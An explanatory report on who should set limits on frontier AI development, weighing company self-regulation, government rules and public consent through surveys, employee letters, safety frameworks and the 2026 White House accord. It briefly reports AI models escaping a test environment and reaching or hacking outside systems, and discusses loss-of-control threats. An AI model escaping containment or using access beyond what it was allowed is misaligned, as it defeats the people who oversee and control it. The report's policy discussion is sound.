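# Who should set limits on AI development: companies, governments or the public

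## What a limit on AI is and who can set one

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and only a handful of companies build them. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google and Meta are among the best known, and all four are American. The companies expect these models to speed up medicine and science, but some of their executives also warn that the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or could escape human control. AI developers, politicians and the public disagree about who should decide how far and how fast AI development may go.

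A limit on AI is a rule that stops or delays the training, release or use of an AI system, or sets conditions for it. Some limits are laws, and others are voluntary commitments, which are promises a company is not legally required to keep. Many of these commitments appear in a company's safety framework, its published policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. "Developer" can mean a company that builds models or a person who works on them, and the two sometimes want different things.

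### Training, release, use and pace

A limit on AI can apply at any point in the development, release or use of a frontier model. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The company that built the model then tests it and releases it for customers to use. The company's own staff also use it, including to help build the next model.

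A limit on training stops or delays the making of a model. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), his main reasons were to secure the weights and to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its makers intend. No security incident had forced the delay.

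A limit on release governs who may get a finished model and when. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). That order applied to models already in use. Pre-release approval is stricter because a company may not release a model until an authority allows it.

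A limit on use restricts what people do with a model rather than the model itself. In New York City, for instance, employers may use an automated tool to decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias.

A limit on pace restricts how quickly each generation of models improves on the last. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research into more capable models. Lotz writes that Amodei presents the wait as a small first step toward a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Such measures are usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI abilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expected that progress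 would "still seem fast" with pacing.

A proposal that restricts only one of these can leave the others open. If a government blocks the release of a dangerous model, customers can't use it, but the company's staff can still use it to build a stronger one unless another rule forbids that. A delay in training doesn't restrict models already on sale. Some proposals don't fit neatly into any of the four. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, the company's leaders call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work) becomes relative to people. Such a cap on ability would presumably have to work through training, pace or both.

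### Writing, checking and enforcing

A limit on AI works only if someone writes the rule, someone checks whether companies follow it, and someone can make a company stop or pay when it does not. People in this debate often talk as if whoever has one of these powers has all three.

Different bodies can write a limit on AI, check that companies comply with it and enforce it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to submit models above a certain threshold of computing power to outside tests for a short list of dangers. Congress would write the rule. Private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could run the tests, but only the government could block a release. Amodei would also accept a government agency as the tester, in which case the government would both check and enforce the limit.

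A company with a voluntary safety framework and no outside checks writes the policy, judges whether a new model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds, and decides what to do if it has. It can let outsiders do the checking and keep the other two roles. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. These evaluators can find and report problems, but under a voluntary arrangement the company still decides whether to stop the model.

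Even writing a limit can involve more than one party. Public authorities set duties for AI developers through California's law on frontier models and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its safety practices meet those duties.

"The government should regulate AI" is a vague position unless it specifies which power the government should have. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five large companies. It found that OpenAI wants to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal office, into the government's central testing body. OpenAI had not addressed whether that office should be able to halt a release, so a reader could see the proposal as strong government control or as hardly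 any.

### Four answers, and how people mix them

Most positions in the dispute draw on four answers.

- Companies should lead, because the people who build the models understand them best and can act fastest. They set limits for themselves or agree on common ones, and law follows later, if at all.
- Government should decide, because only a state can bind every company in its territory, including the unwilling ones. A legislature or an agency sets the rules, and a company that breaks them can lose the right to release its model.
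- No single party should decide, because any party that held all the power could misuse it or simply get things wrong. Companies, governments and independent bodies each hold a part, so that none of them can act unchecked.
- Society must agree first, because everybody bears the risk of the most powerful systems and very few people have had a say. Development beyond some point waits until the public has deliberated and consented.

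Two institutions come up often in the last two answers. An industry standards body is an organisation that companies fund to write rules for them and check that they follow them, often under government supervision. Google has proposed one. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to mirror a population, and its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Supporters of public agreement often ask for consensus, meaning agreement well beyond a bare majority, but proposals differ on how much is enough.

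The four answers are compatible, and speakers often combine them. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national rules. Two months later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that the whole industry would share (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Amodei holds back Anthropic's own training and asks for legislation in the same essay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects government review before release but would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, according to Pielemeier and colleagues.

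Some approaches to setting limits involve more than one of these groups. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 left room for turning its steps into law "over time", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human as a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down, which governments would have to negotiate.

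Government also includes more than one party. In the United States, both the states and the federal government make rules for AI, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge conflicting state laws. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, backs what OpenAI calls reverse federalism: states align their laws first, and a national standard develops from them. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Lehane and Amodei would both call themselves supporters of government rules, but they could still disagree about a particular bill.

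### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For several years, safety-minded companies mainly asked lawmakers for transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei explains that Anthropic did so because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while transparency laws would at least produce evidence for better laws later.

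Amodei thinks that period ended with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts that a White House executive order, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress all appeared within a week in early June 2026. The order only set up a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government exclusive access to a new model for up to thirty days before wider release. But officials went further when they were worried about cyberattacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that they restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice that summer, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's.

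In August an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The main events run as follows:

- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
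- September and December 2025: California, then New York, enacts a transparency law for frontier developers.
- Early June 2026: President Trump signs an order on advanced AI, and OpenAI publishes its blueprint.
- June 11, 2026: Amodei calls for government power to block dangerous models.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models.
- Summer 2026: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body, and Sam Altman of OpenAI an international forum.
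- September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to slow the growth of AI abilities.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- November 2026: Pachocki proposes industry-wide limits.
- November 30, 2026: OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence, and Amodei outlines federal legislation.

### Six tests for any answer

A reader can put the same six questions to every proposal, whoever makes it.

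Whoever sets a limit first needs to understand the models well enough to put it in the right place, because a misplaced limit imposes a burden and protects nobody. Amodei raises two old worries about this. One, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. The other is the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The first worry applies mostly to governments, while the second applies to everyone, including companies.

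It also matters whether the party setting a limit gains by setting it badly. A company loses revenue when it delays a model, but a large company can also profit from a strict rule if its rivals find the rule harder to meet. According to Axios, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while startups and developers of open-source models would find it much harder. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they should restrain. Politicians have their own incentives, including the wish to stay ahead of China.

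A decision is legitimate if the people who live with it have reason to accept the decider's right to make it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. Karpf then asked who should set the pace, and whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection would stand even if Amodei chose the right pace.

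Whoever sets a limit on AI has to act in time, and companies can act much faster than governments. A company can postpone a training run by its own decision, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. AI can change a lot in that time. Amodei writes that four years before the June essay, AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that by the time of the essay they wrote most of the code at the big AI companies. He grants, however, that slowness in government is often good, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily. A party that decides quickly but knows little might well be worse than a slow one.

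A limit also has to be enforceable. Someone must be able to notice and stop a breach, even by a company that never agreed to the limit or that works in another country. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump described the September accord as "morally binding", which leaves unclear what would happen to a signatory that ignored it. A national law carries penalties but is much harder to enforce against developers abroad, which is one reason several of the 2026 proposals include some form of international coordination.

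The last test is protection against abuse of power. An official who can block dangerous models can misuse that power to block the model of a company the president dislikes. Amodei would therefore let the government block models only for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three) and add safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Leaving the decision with companies carries a similar danger, since a firm that alone controls a very powerful model can use or withhold it for its own ends.

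## What the people who build AI say about who should decide

Most public statements from AI companies come from chief executives and policy teams. Engineers and researchers have given their own views mainly through surveys, open letters and, in a few cases, resignations. The surveys reach thousands of people, but most are programmers or academics who don't work on frontier models. The letters and resignations come from inside the frontier companies, but from only a small part of the staff.

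### Surveys before ChatGPT

In January 2018 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked software developers who was primarily responsible for considering the ramifications of AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society*, 47.8% chose the people creating the AI, 27.9% a governmental or other regulatory body, 16.6% prominent industry leaders, and 7.7% nobody. (The article opens by saying that three-quarters chose AI's creators, which its own breakdown contradicts.)

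Those numbers don't show that developers favor self-regulation. Almost two-thirds of respondents placed the duty somewhere inside the industry, but Stack Overflow asked who should think about the consequences, not who should be able to stop a product. A programmer could believe that engineers must consider the harm their work may do and that a regulator should have the last word. Developers also had to choose a single answer, so they couldn't pick both. The most popular answer was the people who create AI, with industry leaders far behind, so the result offers little support for leaving the matter to chief executives.

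More than 100,000 developers took Stack Overflow's 2018 survey, according to *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (Stack Overflow, 2018). Most were ordinary programmers rather than AI specialists. In *Public Data Release of Stack Overflow’s 2018 Developer Survey*, Silge (2018) warned that the sample did not perfectly represent the world's developers, and that groups underrepresented in the industry made up an even smaller share of respondents than of the workforce.

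In a survey published in 2021, 524 machine-learning researchers rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). All of them had published at leading conferences in the field. The table shows their average scores beside those of the US public, which come from a separate, slightly earlier survey.

| Organisation | Machine-learning researchers | US public |
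|---|---|---|
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Technology companies | 0.98 | 1.33 |
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 |

The researchers had little trust in either government or companies, and trusted the two about equally. The public trusted companies somewhat more than government. GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance, also found that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to build AI. The researchers and the public differed most on scientific organisations, which the researchers trusted more, by an average of 0.77 points on a three-point scale.

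That gap shows that researchers trusted bodies run by scientists far more than other organisations, but it doesn't show that they wanted those bodies to set limits on AI. People can trust an organisation without wanting to give it power, and a scientific society can't stop a company's training run. Researchers also belong to these societies and publish through them, so some of the trust is probably trust in their own colleagues. Many members of the public may never have heard of such a body, and people who are unsure often pick an answer near the middle.

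### Two surveys from 2024

The largest recent survey of AI researchers, from University College London, is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

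Two-thirds of them agreed that people who create AI systems ought to be "held responsible for the real-world impacts" of those systems. Holding them responsible requires someone else, such as a court or a regulator. So despite its similarity to the Stack Overflow result, this answer fits government rules at least as well as self-regulation.

Several other answers suggest unease with company control. A majority thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted companies either to get explicit permission or to let creators opt out. Such rules would limit training, but to protect authors and artists rather than to prevent a disaster. Industry researchers and academics gave similar answers, with 43% and 47% respectively wanting companies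 to get explicit permission.

The same researchers showed less interest in giving the public a say. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a fuller report on the survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers wanted public involvement "downstream, not upstream", meaning they would rather consult people about how AI is used than about what gets built. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing about AI worried researchers most, 4.0% gave an answer about regulation (too much, too little or badly made) and 3.9% gave one about the concentration of power. Only 0.1% mentioned the lack of public involvement, though researchers could care about it without it being their greatest worry.

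The second survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), compared American AI experts with the American public. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. The experts all lived in the United States, had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences, and did work related to AI. Pew asked how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

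*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain et al., 2025) reports that 53% of the experts surveyed had little or no confidence in the government, and 55% had little or none in companies. The public was a bit more distrustful of both, at 62% and 59%. A newer Pew poll, reported by The Next Web (2026), put public distrust of the government at 67%.

The two-point difference in the experts' answers is too small to mean anything, so neither side in an argument between companies and government can use it as evidence. But 56% of the experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. They wanted more regulation even though most of them didn't expect the government to regulate well. Those views are consistent, since a person can think a regulator is weak and want to strengthen it, but they don't show which body the experts would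 choose.

Among AI experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. The two groups held similar views of the government. People in industry may see careful work that outsiders miss. They may also have reasons to think well of the firms that pay them, or have chosen to work there because they already did. The survey can't separate these explanations. It does show that how much AI experts seem to trust companies depends on which experts are asked.

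### Who answers a survey

All these surveys may be skewed by self-selection, because people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everybody who started the questionnaire. They analysed replies from about 4% of the people they invited. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 experts and got answers from about 13%. It began offering a $25 gift card after responses were slow at first.

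Who chooses to reply can change a survey's results considerably. Suppose researchers were evenly split on whether AI's creators should be held responsible, and those who agreed were twice as likely to reply. Two-thirds of respondents would then agree, the same share as in the London survey. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection and warn against reading too much into the results, and Pew says its expert figures represent only the experts who responded. A larger sample would not have helped, because inviting more people doesn't change which kinds of people reply.

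Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to another large survey of AI researchers. Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys probably attract people who have less email to answer or strongly want to be heard, and so more junior people. Mitchell also objected that the organisers had left out two conferences on AI and ethics. Pew included both, which may have brought in more people who study the harms of AI.

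Some of these findings are less vulnerable to self-selection than others. Pew's survey found a 21-point gap between university and industry experts, which self-selection could explain only if it had worked quite differently in the two groups. The two-thirds figure from London is less reliable. Neither survey was designed to describe the staff of frontier companies, and both are from 2024, before the events that made the question urgent. The main evidence of what frontier staff think in 2026 is a letter.

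### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If that happens, the signatories wrote, AI systems' abilities could grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them, and society might need more time. But no company or country wants to slow down while its rivals carry on, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist yet.

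The signatories therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask it to slow anything down immediately, and they did not say who should decide when to use the tools. They wrote that "industry, government, and society at large" may all need the option.

The signatories' comments show that people with quite different views accepted that wording. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued that democratic processes should set the pace, and that companies must first disclose more about training and their internal use of models so that the public and policymakers can judge. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the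 world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who signed as Vie McCoy, supported the letter but opposed stopping. They agree that a single company can't solve the problem, but they could disagree about almost any bill.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories at launch. The total kept rising, and the software developer Simon Willison later quoted 1,324. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the launch-day signatory list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller or less involved companies. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names.

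These are large numbers for an open letter but small shares of the companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

- Anthropic: 9.8%
- OpenAI: 3.3%
- Google and its AI division, DeepMind: 1.9%

The Google figure is the least reliable. Trask seems to have counted signatories from anywhere in Google, including its cloud business, but compared them with a headcount closer to DeepMind's alone. The blogger also noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

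Some employees who didn't sign the letter surely disagreed with it, but others may have missed it, feared for their careers or disliked petitions. So the 90% of Anthropic's staff who had not signed by then did not necessarily oppose it. The signatories aren't a representative sample of their colleagues either, because people who felt strongly had more reason to sign. Senior staff were especially well represented, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders.

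### How independent the letter was

The letter is weaker evidence of employees' independent views than its title suggests. Amodei signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of either company took little risk by signing. The risk for staff at Google or Meta was less clear, although senior colleagues there had signed too.

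The statement's mild wording also helped it attract signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, called the statement progress but criticized its "softpedaling". Soares would have asked for an option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. In reply, thezvi agreed with much of this but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. If so, the number of signatures measures support for a modest request but doesn't show how many signatories would back a stronger one.

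Still, more than a thousand people who work at these companies put their names, or at least their employers' names, to the letter's claim that competition keeps companies from slowing down on their own. The letter shouldn't be dismissed as company lobbying, because that claim is awkward for the companies to endorse. It counts against leaving each of them to set its own limits. It counts less against a common limit that companies agree on among themselves, which is roughly what Schulman wanted.

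Staff at AI companies have also written letters criticizing their employers. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic complained about confidentiality agreements that kept them from speaking publicly about risks. They argued that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", The Hill reported. They asked the companies to accept open criticism and to stop using agreements that forbid it. The group was far smaller than the one behind *Pacing the Frontier*, but its members had much more to lose, and six of them stayed anonymous.

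In another open letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They alleged that US officials were pressing AI companies to give up ethical boundaries and were playing the firms off against each other. Anthropic had turned down an arrangement with the military that Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept. The employees wanted companies to keep a limit that, by their account, the government wanted removed. People who build AI don't always see the government as more careful than companies, and someone could reasonably have signed both this letter and *Pacing the Frontier*.

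### Those who left

Some employees concluded that letters were not enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, is on the July list of signatories. In September 2026 Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports.

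People give up more by resigning than by signing a statement, so a resignation is better evidence that they mean what they say. It is much weaker evidence of what anyone else thinks, because two people left while thousands stayed, and those who stay rarely publish their reasons. Coxon's and Robinson's complaints are also about how the companies behave, so they give reasons to doubt that companies should have control, but they don't establish who should have it instead.

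In an October 8 essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on others to follow. The employees who wrote in 2024 had relied on nearly the opposite idea, that insiders can hold a company to account when nobody else can. Similarly, thezvi had urged staff to organise soon, while they still had leverage over their employers. Which advice is better depends on whether worried employees can change what a company does and how easily it can replace them. If many of the most worried people take Bengio's advice, the remaining staff will also seem less worried in the next survey or letter, even if none of them has changed their mind.

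## The case for letting companies lead

People who want companies to lead can still want strict limits, but they think the companies that build frontier models should write them. Their reasons are that these companies know the models best, can change a rule in days, bear the consequences of their own failures and can raise standards across the industry by example. In the autumn of 2026 the US government largely took this side. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on September 29 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

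### Knowledge, speed and the cost of failure

A company's staff choose what a model learns from, watch its abilities appear during training, and test versions that never go on sale. Outsiders learn much of this late or never. In November 2026 OpenAI published scores for how well its models predict text, a rough gauge of general ability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that the scores had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI could see this as it happened, but the public found out about nine months later. A regulator who wrote a limit that spring would have based it on the earlier, slower rate of progress.

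The same episode shows that a company can withhold what it knows from everyone else. Pachocki (2026) explained in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI had thought hard before publishing, because the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". A law could require companies to give such figures to a regulator. The companies' knowledge is therefore a good reason to involve them in writing limits, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to them.

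Companies can act quickly, and that advantage is harder to transfer to anyone else. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A company can also drop a rule that turns out to be pointless, whereas a bad law can stay in force for years. But the company can drop a useful rule just as quickly if following it becomes expensive.

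Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, summarized the commercial argument at the White House when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A model that leaks customers' data or gives dangerous advice costs its maker sales and brings lawsuits, so the maker has good reason to prevent such failures.

That incentive reflects a smaller share of the damage as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Basu writes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In a catastrophe of that size, shareholders would lose their investment and everybody else would bear the rest of the damage.

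### The race to the top

Amodei has a theory of how one careful company can improve the others, which he calls the race to the top. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to adopt similar practices. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee the industry.

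Amodei describes how this works in hiring. Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, and a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the candidate to explain that choice to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". A rival that keeps losing good researchers has a business reason to copy the practice, even if its managers care little about safety. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

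This is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and in his account of hiring he names neither a practice that spread this way nor a company that copied it. The pressure can also work only on things that candidates see and care about. They will notice whether a company publishes risk reports, but they probably won't know if it tests its safeguards badly. Candidates have influence because they are scarce, and if AI takes over enough of the research, companies will need fewer of them and lose less when one refuses to join.

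OpenAI's decision to publish its scores put some of the pressure that Amodei describes on his own company, Anthropic. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who remarked that OpenAI had now shared more than Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR also hoped other companies would follow. Anthropic missed out on some praise, a much smaller penalty than losing customers or staff.

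Amodei admits that, under this theory, a company influences others more when it leads, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and he thinks its record supports the strategy. His claim that the world faces less risk than it would without Anthropic is hard to check, because nobody can observe the alternative.

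### Zuckerberg's case against gatekeepers

Mark Zuckerberg also opposes government control over releases, but he does so because he distrusts any small group that controls the most powerful AI, whereas Amodei wants a careful company in the lead. Zuckerberg set out his view in an essay on August 10, 2026, according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026).

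Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that people disagree about what makes a good life, so neither a superintelligence nor a few experts who control one should decide for everybody. He adds that major inventions have often come from outside established institutions, as the airplane came from two brothers with a bicycle shop. He also sees little reason in history to hope that an absolute power, however enlightened, will look after people well. He therefore wants everyone to have superintelligence and to direct it toward their own goals.

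It follows fairly directly that no office should approve models before release, because whoever approves a model decides what everybody else may use. Zuckerberg would instead give officials early access to models. They could learn of a danger that way, but they could not keep the model from the public.

Zuckerberg's supporters could also borrow an argument against review from old disputes about medicines. Officials get blamed for approving a harmful product, but hardly anyone notices when they delay a useful one, so they may be too cautious even if they are honest and competent.

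Wide access works best as a safeguard where defenders can use the same tool as attackers. If everyone has a model that finds flaws in software, for instance, the software's maintainers can use it to find and fix them first. Wide access works much less well against biological weapons, because one person with a capable model might start an outbreak, and well-meaning people with the same model could not bring back those who died. Zuckerberg's argument shows why a gatekeeper is dangerous, but it doesn't show that having no gatekeeper is safer for every kind of risk.

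The argument also counts against companies, because a firm that decides what billions of people may do with its model is a gatekeeper too. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction that keeps the price of extra computing power low, but Meta would still run the service and write its terms. Meta would give up more control by letting anyone download the weights. According to Griffin and Wagner, Meta said for years that it favoured this but has changed course over the past year or so, although Zuckerberg still supports open models. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so mistakes in this kind of release are also the hardest to fix.

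### How a safety framework works

Companies that set their own limits usually do so through a safety framework. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The company has tightened its controls since the version of April 2025, but that version shows the usual sequence clearly:

1. **Ability test.** Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. They start with automated tests and can add slower studies, such as trials with outside experts.
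2. **Threshold.** They compare the results with two levels. A model is "High" if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, for instance, a model is High if it gives real help to a novice who is trying to make a known biological or chemical threat.
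3. **Safeguard.** A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. These can include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it and protecting its weights from theft. A Critical model needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.
4. **Release decision.** A group of senior staff reviews the evidence on both abilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the company's board oversees the process.

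Unlike a promise to "be careful", a framework like this commits the company before anyone knows how much money a particular model could make, and it lets employees and outsiders compare what the company did with what it said it would do.

But people at the company use their judgment at every step. They choose the tests, and a test that is too easy or too hard can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. They also decide which safeguards are adequate. The 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. This clause makes business sense because OpenAI's restraint achieves less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, but it also lets the least careful company influence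 how careful the others are.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies accepted some common promises at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits on one page. Five of them build frontier models, and Nvidia sells most of the industry its chips. The accord has four layers of control:

- internal controls on how the company develops and uses its models
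- an internal team with the power to check that staff follow those controls
- outside auditors
- oversight by the company's board

Each layer is meant to catch what the one before it misses. Engineers under pressure to finish a model may skip a test, so someone with authority inside the company must be able to object. Managers may overrule that person, so outsiders also check, and the board can act on what they find. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, an internal team that can only warn is not enough.

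No law obliges the companies to do any of this. Basu says the accord makes self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of alarming safety failures. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The signatories and their host interpreted the accord differently. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and seemed to consider that sufficient. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg, according to Open Magazine, stressed that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended.

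The one-page accord is mainly about who checks a company. It has little room to say which result should make a company stop, so two companies could both comply even if one released a model that the other would hold back. To remove that difference, the companies need a common measure and a common limit.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed such a measure, and Sam Altman immediately backed him. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made common limits part of the company's public position. Altman presented the idea as a way to carry out the accord, in which the companies had agreed to develop standards and best practices.

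The measure is log-perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, researchers look up the probability it gave to the token that really came next, take the logarithm and reverse the sign. They average the result over all the tokens in the text:

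log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Using natural logarithms, their negative log-probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, which average 0.80. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

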